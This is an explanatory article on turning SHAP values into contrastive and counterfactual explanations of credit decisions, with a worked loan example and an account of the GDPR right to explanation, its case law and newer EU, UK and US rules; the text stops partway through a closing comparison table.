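# Generating counterfactual and contrastive explanations from SHAP values for the right to explanation in EU data protection law

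## SHAP values, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

Banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, insure or hire. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of some of these decisions. Many of the models combine their inputs in ways that even their developers cannot follow, so organisations need a method for producing explanations. One of the most popular is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the model's score for one person among the inputs that produced it. The resulting shares are called SHAP values.

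An applicant rejected by a bank usually wants something other than a list of each feature's contribution to the decision. She may ask why the bank refused her rather than approving her, which calls for a contrastive explanation, or what change in her data would have led to approval, which calls for a counterfactual. Researchers have devised ways to derive both from SHAP values, but this takes some work because a SHAP value on its own is neither.

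### A loan model

A small invented model makes the differences visible. A lender scores applicants on three features (a feature is one input to a model):

score = 2 × income − debt share + 3 × account age

Income is in thousands of euros a year, debt share is the percentage of income spent on debt payments, and account age is in years. The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, spends 40 percent of it on debt payments and opened her account two years ago. Her score is 60 − 40 + 6 = 26, which is 14 points short, so the lender refuses her.

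The model produces a score, and the lender makes the decision by comparing that score with a threshold. Applicants with 41 and 90 points get the same decision, while applicants with 39 and 41 get opposite ones. Lenders usually compute SHAP values for the score, but the applicant's complaint is about the decision.

### How SHAP values divide a score

The underlying idea comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players who earn a payoff together should divide it, given what each smaller group could have earned alone. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, sets out, Shapley laid down a few axioms. The shares must add up to the whole payoff, and a player who adds nothing to any group must get nothing. Relabelling the players must not alter what anyone gets, and the shares from two games added together must equal the sum of the shares from each. Only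 one rule of division satisfies all of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied that rule to models, with features as the players and the score as the payoff. The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* ranges over every subset of *F* that excludes feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's score when only the features in *S* are known. The difference at the end is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights this change by the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding *i*, taken over all orderings.

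Calculating *v(S)* requires a definition of "removing" a feature, because a loan model cannot score an applicant who has no income entry. An older method retrains the model without the removed features, once for every possible group of features, which quickly takes too much computation. SHAP instead fills in values from a reference group (the papers say "background dataset"), a set of people with whom the applicant is in effect compared. The features in *S* keep the applicant's own values, while the others take the values of each member of the reference group in turn. *v(S)* is the average of the model's scores for these combinations.

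Suppose the lender wants to remove account age, and the reference group has two members, with accounts 2 and 10 years old. The applicant's income and debt share stay at 30 and 40. She scores 26 with the first account age and 50 with the second, for an average of 38.

Now take a full reference group whose average member earns €40,000, spends 30 percent on debt payments and has a six-year-old account. Such a person scores 80 − 30 + 18 = 68. Because the loan model is linear (it only multiplies features by fixed weights and adds them up), 68 is also the average score of the whole group, and the averages are all that the calculation needs. Three features give eight possible groups:

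| Features at the applicant's own values | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 68 |
| income | 48 |
| debt share | 58 |
| account age | 56 |
| income and debt share | 38 |
| income and account age | 36 |
| debt share and account age | 46 |
| all three | 26 |

Income can be added first, after debt share, after account age, or after both. The score then falls from 68 to 48, from 58 to 38, from 56 to 36 or from 46 to 26, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Every fall is 20 points, so the weighted average is too, and the SHAP value of income is −20. The same calculation gives −10 for debt share and −12 for account age. The three values add up to −42, which is the difference between the average score of 68 and the applicant's 26. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that doesn't need the table. The SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the person's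 value and the average. For income, that is 2 × (30 − 40) = −20.

Averaging over orders affects the result only when features interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 6 points from anyone who earns under €35,000 and spends more than 35 percent on debt payments, and the reference group consists of one person with the average values. In each order, the whole deduction goes to whichever of income and debt share joins second. The Shapley formula splits it evenly between them, so income gets −23 and debt share −13, while account age stays at −12.

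Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division of its kind with three properties. The shares add up to the score, which they call local accuracy. A feature absent from the input gets nothing. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share does not fall. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley's rule to an improvised one, but it takes *v* as given, so it doesn't determine who belongs in the reference group. A different group gives the same applicant different SHAP values.

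It also doesn't specify how to borrow the missing values. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, once the applicant's income is fixed at 30, her debt share should come from people who also earn about 30, and they may well carry heavier debts than most. Lundberg and Lee then simplify by treating features as independent, so the debt share is borrowed from everybody, whatever their income. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) does the same, as does the calculation above. As a result, some of the hybrids may resemble no real applicant.

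Computing exact SHAP values can also take a lot of computing time, because the number of groups doubles with every feature. A model with 20 features has over a million groups. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which scores a sample of the groups and estimates the shares by weighted regression. For models built from decision trees, which are common in finance, Albini and colleagues point to a later algorithm that computes the exact values quickly.

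### "Why this rather than that?"

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what did not (the foil). In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton takes up the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not stocking enough food. Lipton argues that the two people are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food reserves explains why it came to India rather than to other countries.

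*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes Lipton's 1990 condition that the explanation must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose a colleague of the loan applicant also earns €30,000 and also opened an account two years ago, but spends only 20 percent on debt payments. The colleague scores 46 and gets the loan. The applicant's debt share explains why the lender refused her rather than the colleague. Her income also lowered her score, but the colleague's income lowered the colleague's score by the same amount, so income cannot explain the difference.

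Lipton requires a contrastive explanation to cite an actual difference between the fact and the foil. He reached this view by disagreeing with David Lewis, who had proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis gave the example of a visit to Monash University rather than Oxford, which he explained by an invitation from Monash. In Lipton's variation, both universities send invitations. The Monash invitation still passes Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it does not explain the choice.

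Miller's (2017) survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on more than 250 publications, brought this literature to computer scientists. According to Miller, people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and the foil, which they often leave unspoken, is what they had expected. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than switching on the air conditioning.

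A rejected loan applicant can have several foils in mind. She may wonder why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. Miller takes these three types of contrast (between properties, objects and times) from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber.

"Why refused rather than approved?" looks like the most natural of these questions, but approval is simply the absence of refusal, and Miller reports Lipton's finding that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" requires giving all the causes of P. The saving in effort that makes contrastive explanations attractive therefore requires a definite case to compare with. Lipton thought that such comparisons often stand in for a question about one person. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill tends to be interested in what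 would have been different had Smith stayed healthy, and uses Jones for comparison because Jones is easier to observe.

The reference group in a SHAP calculation can serve as the comparison case, as Jones does. The average applicant in the example scores 68 and would get the loan, so the SHAP values roughly explain why the lender refused this applicant when it would approve an average one. Her lower income accounts for 20 of the 42 points between them, her newer account for 12 and her higher debt share for 10. Lipton had left open what to do when two cases differ in several ways, and SHAP values offer one answer by giving each difference a weight.

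Some philosophers doubt that contrast deserves this much attention. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports an objection from Ruben, who questions whether causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that older theories can handle the ones that are. This objection matters little for the applicant, because she expected a loan and did not get one, and people do ask contrastive questions in that situation.

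### What would have led to approval

A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual here states the outcome that would have followed from different inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain automated decisions in this form, with the GDPR in mind. In their example, a lender turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted the loan on £45,000. In general, the explanation names some variables and their actual values, then gives other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call this the "closest possible world", a phrase borrowed from philosophy.

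Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or do better next time, and they argued that none of this requires an account of the model's internal logic. A large model may have millions of internal variables, which no layperson could use and the organisation may want to keep secret. A counterfactual shows only how the result depends on facts about the person. At the time, they read the GDPR as containing no binding right to explanation, but they recommended counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required them.

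To find a counterfactual, they keep the model fixed and search over inputs. For a person with data *x* and a target score *y′*, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the altered person's score *f(x′)* is from the target, and *d(x, x′)* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and the search raises it step by step until the score is close enough to the target. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies from person to person, and adding up the results. A €5,000 change in income therefore counts for less when incomes vary widely.

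In the loan example, the target score is 40. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 (thousand euros) for income, 10 (percentage points) for debt share and 3 (years) for account age. Raising the score by one point then adds 1/20 of a unit of distance through income, 1/10 through debt share and 1/9 through account age. Income adds the least distance per point, so the search changes only income. With λ at 0.01, it stops at an income of €35,750 and a score of 37.5, which is still a refusal. With λ at 1, it comes within 0.025 points of the target. As λ increases further, the income approaches €37,000, and the lender can write, "Had your income been €37,000, we would have approved the loan."

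The applicant would also have reached 40 with a debt share of 26 percent, or with an account four years and eight months older. Wachter and colleagues think a varied set of counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, which may involve something the person cannot change.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" shows that the counterfactual a search finds depends heavily on the distance measure. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and the search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, it gave one Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 a race value of −0.3, although the variable can only be 0 or 1. When race was restricted to those values, the search changed the student's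 race to white and raised the grade-point average to 5.3, beyond the normal range. After the distance measure was adjusted for how much each variable varies, the grade-point average was a believable 3.4, with a higher exam score making up the difference. The student's race still changed to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

A counterfactual of this type describes only the model, not the rest of the world. Wachter and colleagues state that their method needs no knowledge of causes. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the main algorithms in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and regard this as a serious weakness, because people may mistake a correlation for a cause. The loan example shows the problem on a small scale. If the applicant got a raise and her debt payments stayed the same, her debt share would fall,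 but the counterfactual holds it at 40 percent.

### Why −20 does not mean €20,000

The applicant cannot work out from the SHAP value of −20 for income how much more income she needed. The value reflects the €10,000 gap between her income and the average applicant's, at two points per thousand euros, but she needed only €7,000 more. With the average income she would have scored 46, which is above the threshold, while with the average debt share she would have scored only 36, which is below it.

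The Shapley formula does not include the threshold. If the lender raised the threshold from 40 to 60, her SHAP values would remain −20, −10 and −12, but the income she needed would rise from €37,000 to €47,000. If the lender lowered the threshold to 20, she would be approved with the same SHAP values.

The applicant also cannot tell from a SHAP value whether to increase or decrease a feature. In the loan model, the direction is obvious from the formula, but applicants rarely see it, and in more complicated models, an increase can help one person while a decrease helps another. Albini and colleagues construct an example in which two people have similar SHAP values but must move the same feature in opposite directions to get a better decision.

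The counterfactual is also incomplete, because an applicant who learns only that €37,000 would have been enough does not find out that her debt share and account age put her 22 points behind the average applicant. Chou and colleagues write that counterfactuals in general show which changes would achieve a goal but do less to explain why the present outcome came about. The contrast with the colleague gives yet another answer, since debt share was the entire explanation there, although it has the smallest SHAP value of the three features.

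### Why organisations want to reuse SHAP values

Many organisations already compute SHAP values. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 81 percent of the firms using AI used some method to explain their models, and 64 percent used Shapley additive explanations. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which usually means a large collection of decision trees, and exact SHAP values for such models take little computation. The survey covers only the UK and does not show how many firms pass these explanations on to customers. But a firm that already computes SHAP values to check its models has an incentive to use them for customer explanations too.

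SHAP values also have an attractive format, because one number per feature is compact and easy to turn into a ranked list of reasons. American credit rules require roughly such a list when a lender turns someone down. A single counterfactual gives the applicant no choice between routes to approval, and a long list of them is tiring to read. Albini and colleagues cite this as their reason for keeping the simple form of SHAP values while trying to make them useful to people who want a different decision. In *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, Rathi (2019) had already tried to derive both kinds of explanation from SHAP values, citing the GDPR as the reason.

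## Which decisions give a person the right to an explanation

The GDPR requires a controller to explain only a particular class of decisions, even if it computes SHAP values for every score. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone, for instance her ability to repay a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) splits the Article 22 test into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and its effects must be serious enough.

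### Serious effects and human involvement

The effects are usually the easiest condition to check. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when a company cancels a contract or an authority refuses a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. Most targeted advertising has neither kind of effect.

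The word "solely" is harder to apply, because organisations can put a person somewhere in almost any process. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, wrote in its 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. It expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and to consider all relevant data.

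If the lender's software compares the applicant's 26 points with the threshold of 40 and sends out the refusal, the decision is solely automated. It is still solely automated if a loan officer confirms every refusal with a click. But if the officer reads the file, sees that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, and is free to approve her despite the score, the decision falls outside Article 22, even if the officer refuses her.

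A Dutch court applied this distinction to four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in three of the four cases, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. SHAP values may help a loan officer understand a score, but they don't give her the authority to overrule it. A lender that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 should therefore keep evidence of what its reviewers do, such as how often they depart from the model.

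### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which used to leave a gap in the right to an explanation. The agency could say that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan, and the bank could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

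A bank turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against the agency. The applicant went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

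The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low, which meant that the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court also reasoned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not have demanded the logic of the score from the agency or obtained it from the bank, which did not have it.

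Suppose a credit agency runs the three-feature loan model, and the lender refuses everyone who scores below 40. The agency then owes the applicant an explanation. Only the agency can readily compute her SHAP values, because the calculation requires access to the model. The lender also owes her an explanation if its refusal is automatic.

The judgment sets no numerical test for "strongly", so the position is less clear when a lender combines the agency's score with other information. If the score is one feature in the lender's own model, a large SHAP value for it suggests that the lender relied heavily on it for that applicant. It does not show that the lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score, as in the case before the Court. Records of past decisions would be better evidence of that pattern.

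### Exceptions, safeguards and duties to inform

The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, and the Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA. The three exceptions allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A controller may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in such a decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

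A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards. Under Article 22(3), these must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 22(3) does not list an explanation, although recital 71 mentions one.

Three other articles use the same words to require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14(2)(g) when it gets them elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Under both, the controller must inform her without being asked, usually before it has made a decision. Article 15(1)(h)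 gives her the right to request the information, including after the controller has decided against her. The controller normally has one month to reply.

In the loan example, the lender would mention automated scoring in the privacy notice that the applicant sees when she applies. Once the lender has refused her, she can make an access request under Article 15. She has a right to the explanation whichever exception the lender relies on, including her own consent to automated scoring, and even if no exception covers the decision.

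### The dispute over whether the right existed

For several years, legal scholars disagreed about whether these provisions together gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Only recital 71 clearly provides for the second, in the words "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", and recitals help to interpret EU legislation but are not binding by themselves. The European Parliament had proposed including an explanation among the safeguards in the binding text, but the final version left it out, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took to be deliberate.

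They also argued from timing. A controller that informs people when it collects their data cannot explain a decision it has not yet taken, so Articles 13 and 14 can only require a general description of the system. Article 15 repeats the same phrase, and they gave it the same meaning there. The forward-looking reference to "envisaged" consequences seemed to support them. They concluded that the GDPR contained only a limited "right to be informed".

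Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. In their view, information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and it should at least enable her to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explanations of a system can be so clearly separated from explanations of individual decisions. Most models always return the same output for the same input, so a full enough account of the system, together with the person's data, also explains the decision about her.

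That holds for the small loan model. An applicant who knows the three weights and the threshold can work out that she has 26 points and is 14 short. This kind of information helps much less with a model made of a thousand decision trees. The lender could truthfully describe how such models work and still leave her with no idea why it refused her.

The argument from timing was always weaker for Article 15, because people can request access after the decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice affirmed in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. The judgment settled that the right exists, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had disputed. They had also warned that any such right would be narrow, because a little genuine human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22,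 and the judgment did not disprove this.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. This was the second-largest penalty under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

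The decision was based on the two conditions that matter most in practice. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, received the original complaint and worked with its Dutch counterpart. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) cites "the complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The deactivations also affected drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. This reasoning did not depend on how sophisticated the software was. A rule that blocks any driver whose average rating drops below a fixed number is as much an automated decision as the output of a complex model.

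The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which breached Article 13. Better information would not have remedied the first violation, which was separate. A controller that gives everyone an excellent SHAP-based explanation still breaks the law if none of the three exceptions covers its decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine. It told Reuters that it strongly disagrees with the decision and that its policies include human reviews, so the courts may have to examine how much its reviewers did.

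### Decisions in which a human takes part

Newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. They also differ from the GDPR in who has to provide the explanation.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who owes the explanation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which can be a credit agency | 25 May 2018 |
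| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The creditor | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act (2024/1689), Article 86 | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk AI system | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 (disputable) |
| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system takes or supports | The platform | 2 December 2026 |

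Because the loan officer gave the application a proper reading, the refusal falls outside Article 22 and carries no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The applicant still has that right under the Consumer Credit Directive, because the assessment involved automated processing. She can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review. The lender must answer even if it bought the score from an agency, so it needs a contract that gives it the necessary information.

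The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000. It does not cover mortgages or credit for small businesses, which are not consumers. Because a directive takes effect through national legislation, an applicant has to rely on her own country's version of Article 18(8).

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include systems for recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 therefore matters most to people the other rules do not cover, such as a job applicant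 rejected by a recruiter who had looked at a model's ranking.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act is also limited to AI systems, which have to infer from their input how to generate an output. If the lender's staff chose the three weights in the loan model by hand, the model probably does not qualify as an AI system.

It is harder to tell whether Article 86 applies yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is a remedy in Chapter IX. If the delay covers only Chapter III, as the European Commission had proposed, people have been able to invoke Article 86 since August 2026. A deployer could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also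 in Chapter III, so no system will count as high-risk until December 2027. The view that Article 86 already applies fits the structure of the Act better, but until a court or regulator confirms it, it is safer for an applicant to rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

For platform workers such as the Uber drivers, the Platform Work Directive requires more than an explanation. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons for it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

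### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission also wants to amend the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. The package would change two of the provisions that the right to an explanation depends on.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also loosen the contract exception. At present, a refused loan applicant can argue that automation was not necessary because an employee could have assessed her application just as well. Under the proposal, she could no longer rely on that argument. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit.

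The second change, on access requests, would amend Article 12(5), which governs when a controller may refuse a request or charge for it. Controllers could then turn down people who use their access rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the amendments to four past workplace cases. The researchers concluded that an employer could reject a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. They also thought Uber would have had a stronger defence in the deactivation case.

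The change to access requests would weaken the right to an explanation more than the change to Article 22 would. The duty to explain automated decisions would remain even if a looser Article 22 made more of them lawful. But if a lender could refuse an access request because the applicant plans to sue, many of the people who most need an explanation could lose it.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have pulled back from parts of this plan. By March 2026 a first compromise draft no longer contained the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps Article 22 as a right of the individual, but its recitals state that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have taken. On access requests, the draft requires the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention",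 close to what the EU's data protection authorities had recommended. One of its examples of abuse is a request meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a lender facing a lawsuit might try to interpret those words too broadly.

The member states agreed on their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it may depart from the May draft. In the European Parliament, a committee draft from June largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), but Parliament as a whole has not adopted a position. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reported in late November that the final negotiations between the institutions had not begun. The responsible commissioner hoped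 for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expected it to take longer. For now, Articles 12, 15 and 22 apply unchanged.

### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom inherited the GDPR but loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the British version. Controllers may now make significant decisions by automated means without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which is much the same trigger as in the EU.

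California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Consumers can ask the business about the system's logic and how the business used the output in their case, and can often opt out. But the underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal law, so many refused borrowers will depend on the adverse action notices that federal credit rules already require.

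Colorado's 2024 statute, SB 24-205, set a lower threshold for automation by covering decisions in which an AI system was a "substantial factor", even if a human made the final choice. It required the deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature addressed the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189, so deployers in Colorado should not rely on the 2024 text for their duties.

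## What the explanation must say, and what may be kept secret

Dun & Bradstreet Austria is the leading case on what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) GDPR. It arose from a phone contract for €10 a month.

### A phone contract and a favourable score

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more than it already had.

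According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told CK very little about her score, saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Even if true, this would not have explained the result. Suppose every feature in the loan model had a weight of one point per unit. The applicant's gaps to the average would then give SHAP values of −10 for income, −10 for debt share and −4 for account age, so account age would have much less influence than the other two despite the equal weights.

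The score that the agency disclosed also contradicted the refusal, because it showed CK to have very good credit standing. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then turned to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court suspected that the agency's information was false and asked an expert what the agency had to disclose at a minimum. The expert listed:

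- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) adds in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable profiles that were not anonymised. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

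### What the Court required

The CJEU first compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" means useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the German one can mean intelligible or informative. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the person must be able to both understand and use the explanation.

The information must enable a person to express her point of view and contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it (paragraphs 55 to 58 of the judgment). The Court therefore recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result. The controller must give this explanation in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

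The words "actually applied" come from CK's situation. If the operator had relied on a different profile from the one the agency showed her, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the profile the operator used (paragraph 65). A lender that uses SHAP values has to avoid a similar mismatch. If it retrains its model in March and uses the new version to explain a January refusal, the SHAP values won't describe the model that produced the refusal.

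Under paragraph 59, a controller cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list is therefore not a sufficient answer, but the paragraph does not forbid formulas. The loan model fits on one line, and many applicants could use it to check their own score. Richard de la Tour thought a controller could volunteer technical details as long as it also explained them.

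Under paragraph 61, a controller must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data the procedure used, however complex the calculation. The Article 29 Working Party had taken the same position in its guidelines, which Richard de la Tour quotes. It advised controllers to find simple ways of stating the rationale or the criteria, and to give the factors and their respective "weight" on an aggregate level.

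Richard de la Tour argued in his opinion that the information had to be complete enough for the person to verify that the stated method and criteria led to the result. The CJEU left this requirement out of its answer and noted only that people can check the accuracy of their personal data under a different part of Article 15. The applicant therefore has a right to a true explanation, but the judgment gives her no general right to the material she would need to test it herself.

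### Paragraph 62 and counterfactuals

Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes closest to endorsing a particular technique. It says that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation such as "Had your income been €37,000, we would have approved the loan" fits this description well.

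The word "could" in the paragraph leaves the assessment to the national court, so a lender that sends a counterfactual has no guarantee that the court will find it adequate in a particular case. "Inter alia" means that other kinds of explanation may also be enough. A lender is therefore free to explain a refusal without a counterfactual.

The paragraph also concerns whether an explanation is transparent and intelligible, and it does not remove the requirement in paragraph 61 that the person understand which data the controller used. An applicant who learns only about the €37,000 could not object, for example, that the lender had recorded the wrong opening date for her account. A list of the data used would solve this problem with little extra work.

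The meaning of a "different result" is less clear. The Court elsewhere gives a credit profile as an example of a result, so a different score may qualify even if the decision stays the same. The explanation "With an income of €35,000, you would have scored 36" would then be acceptable, although 36 points still mean a refusal. This reading helps credit agencies, which can recalculate a score but may not know each lender's threshold. An explanation that includes the threshold is much more useful to the applicant.

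### A checklist

A lender can use the judgment and the guidelines to list what an explanation should contain, then compare the three kinds of explanation against that list. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of the judgment.

| Content | SHAP chart | Contrastive statement | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the lender used (61) | Yes, if it includes every feature | Only those that differ from the comparison case | Only those that change |
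| The procedure actually applied (58, 66) | No | No | No, apart from a hint at the threshold |
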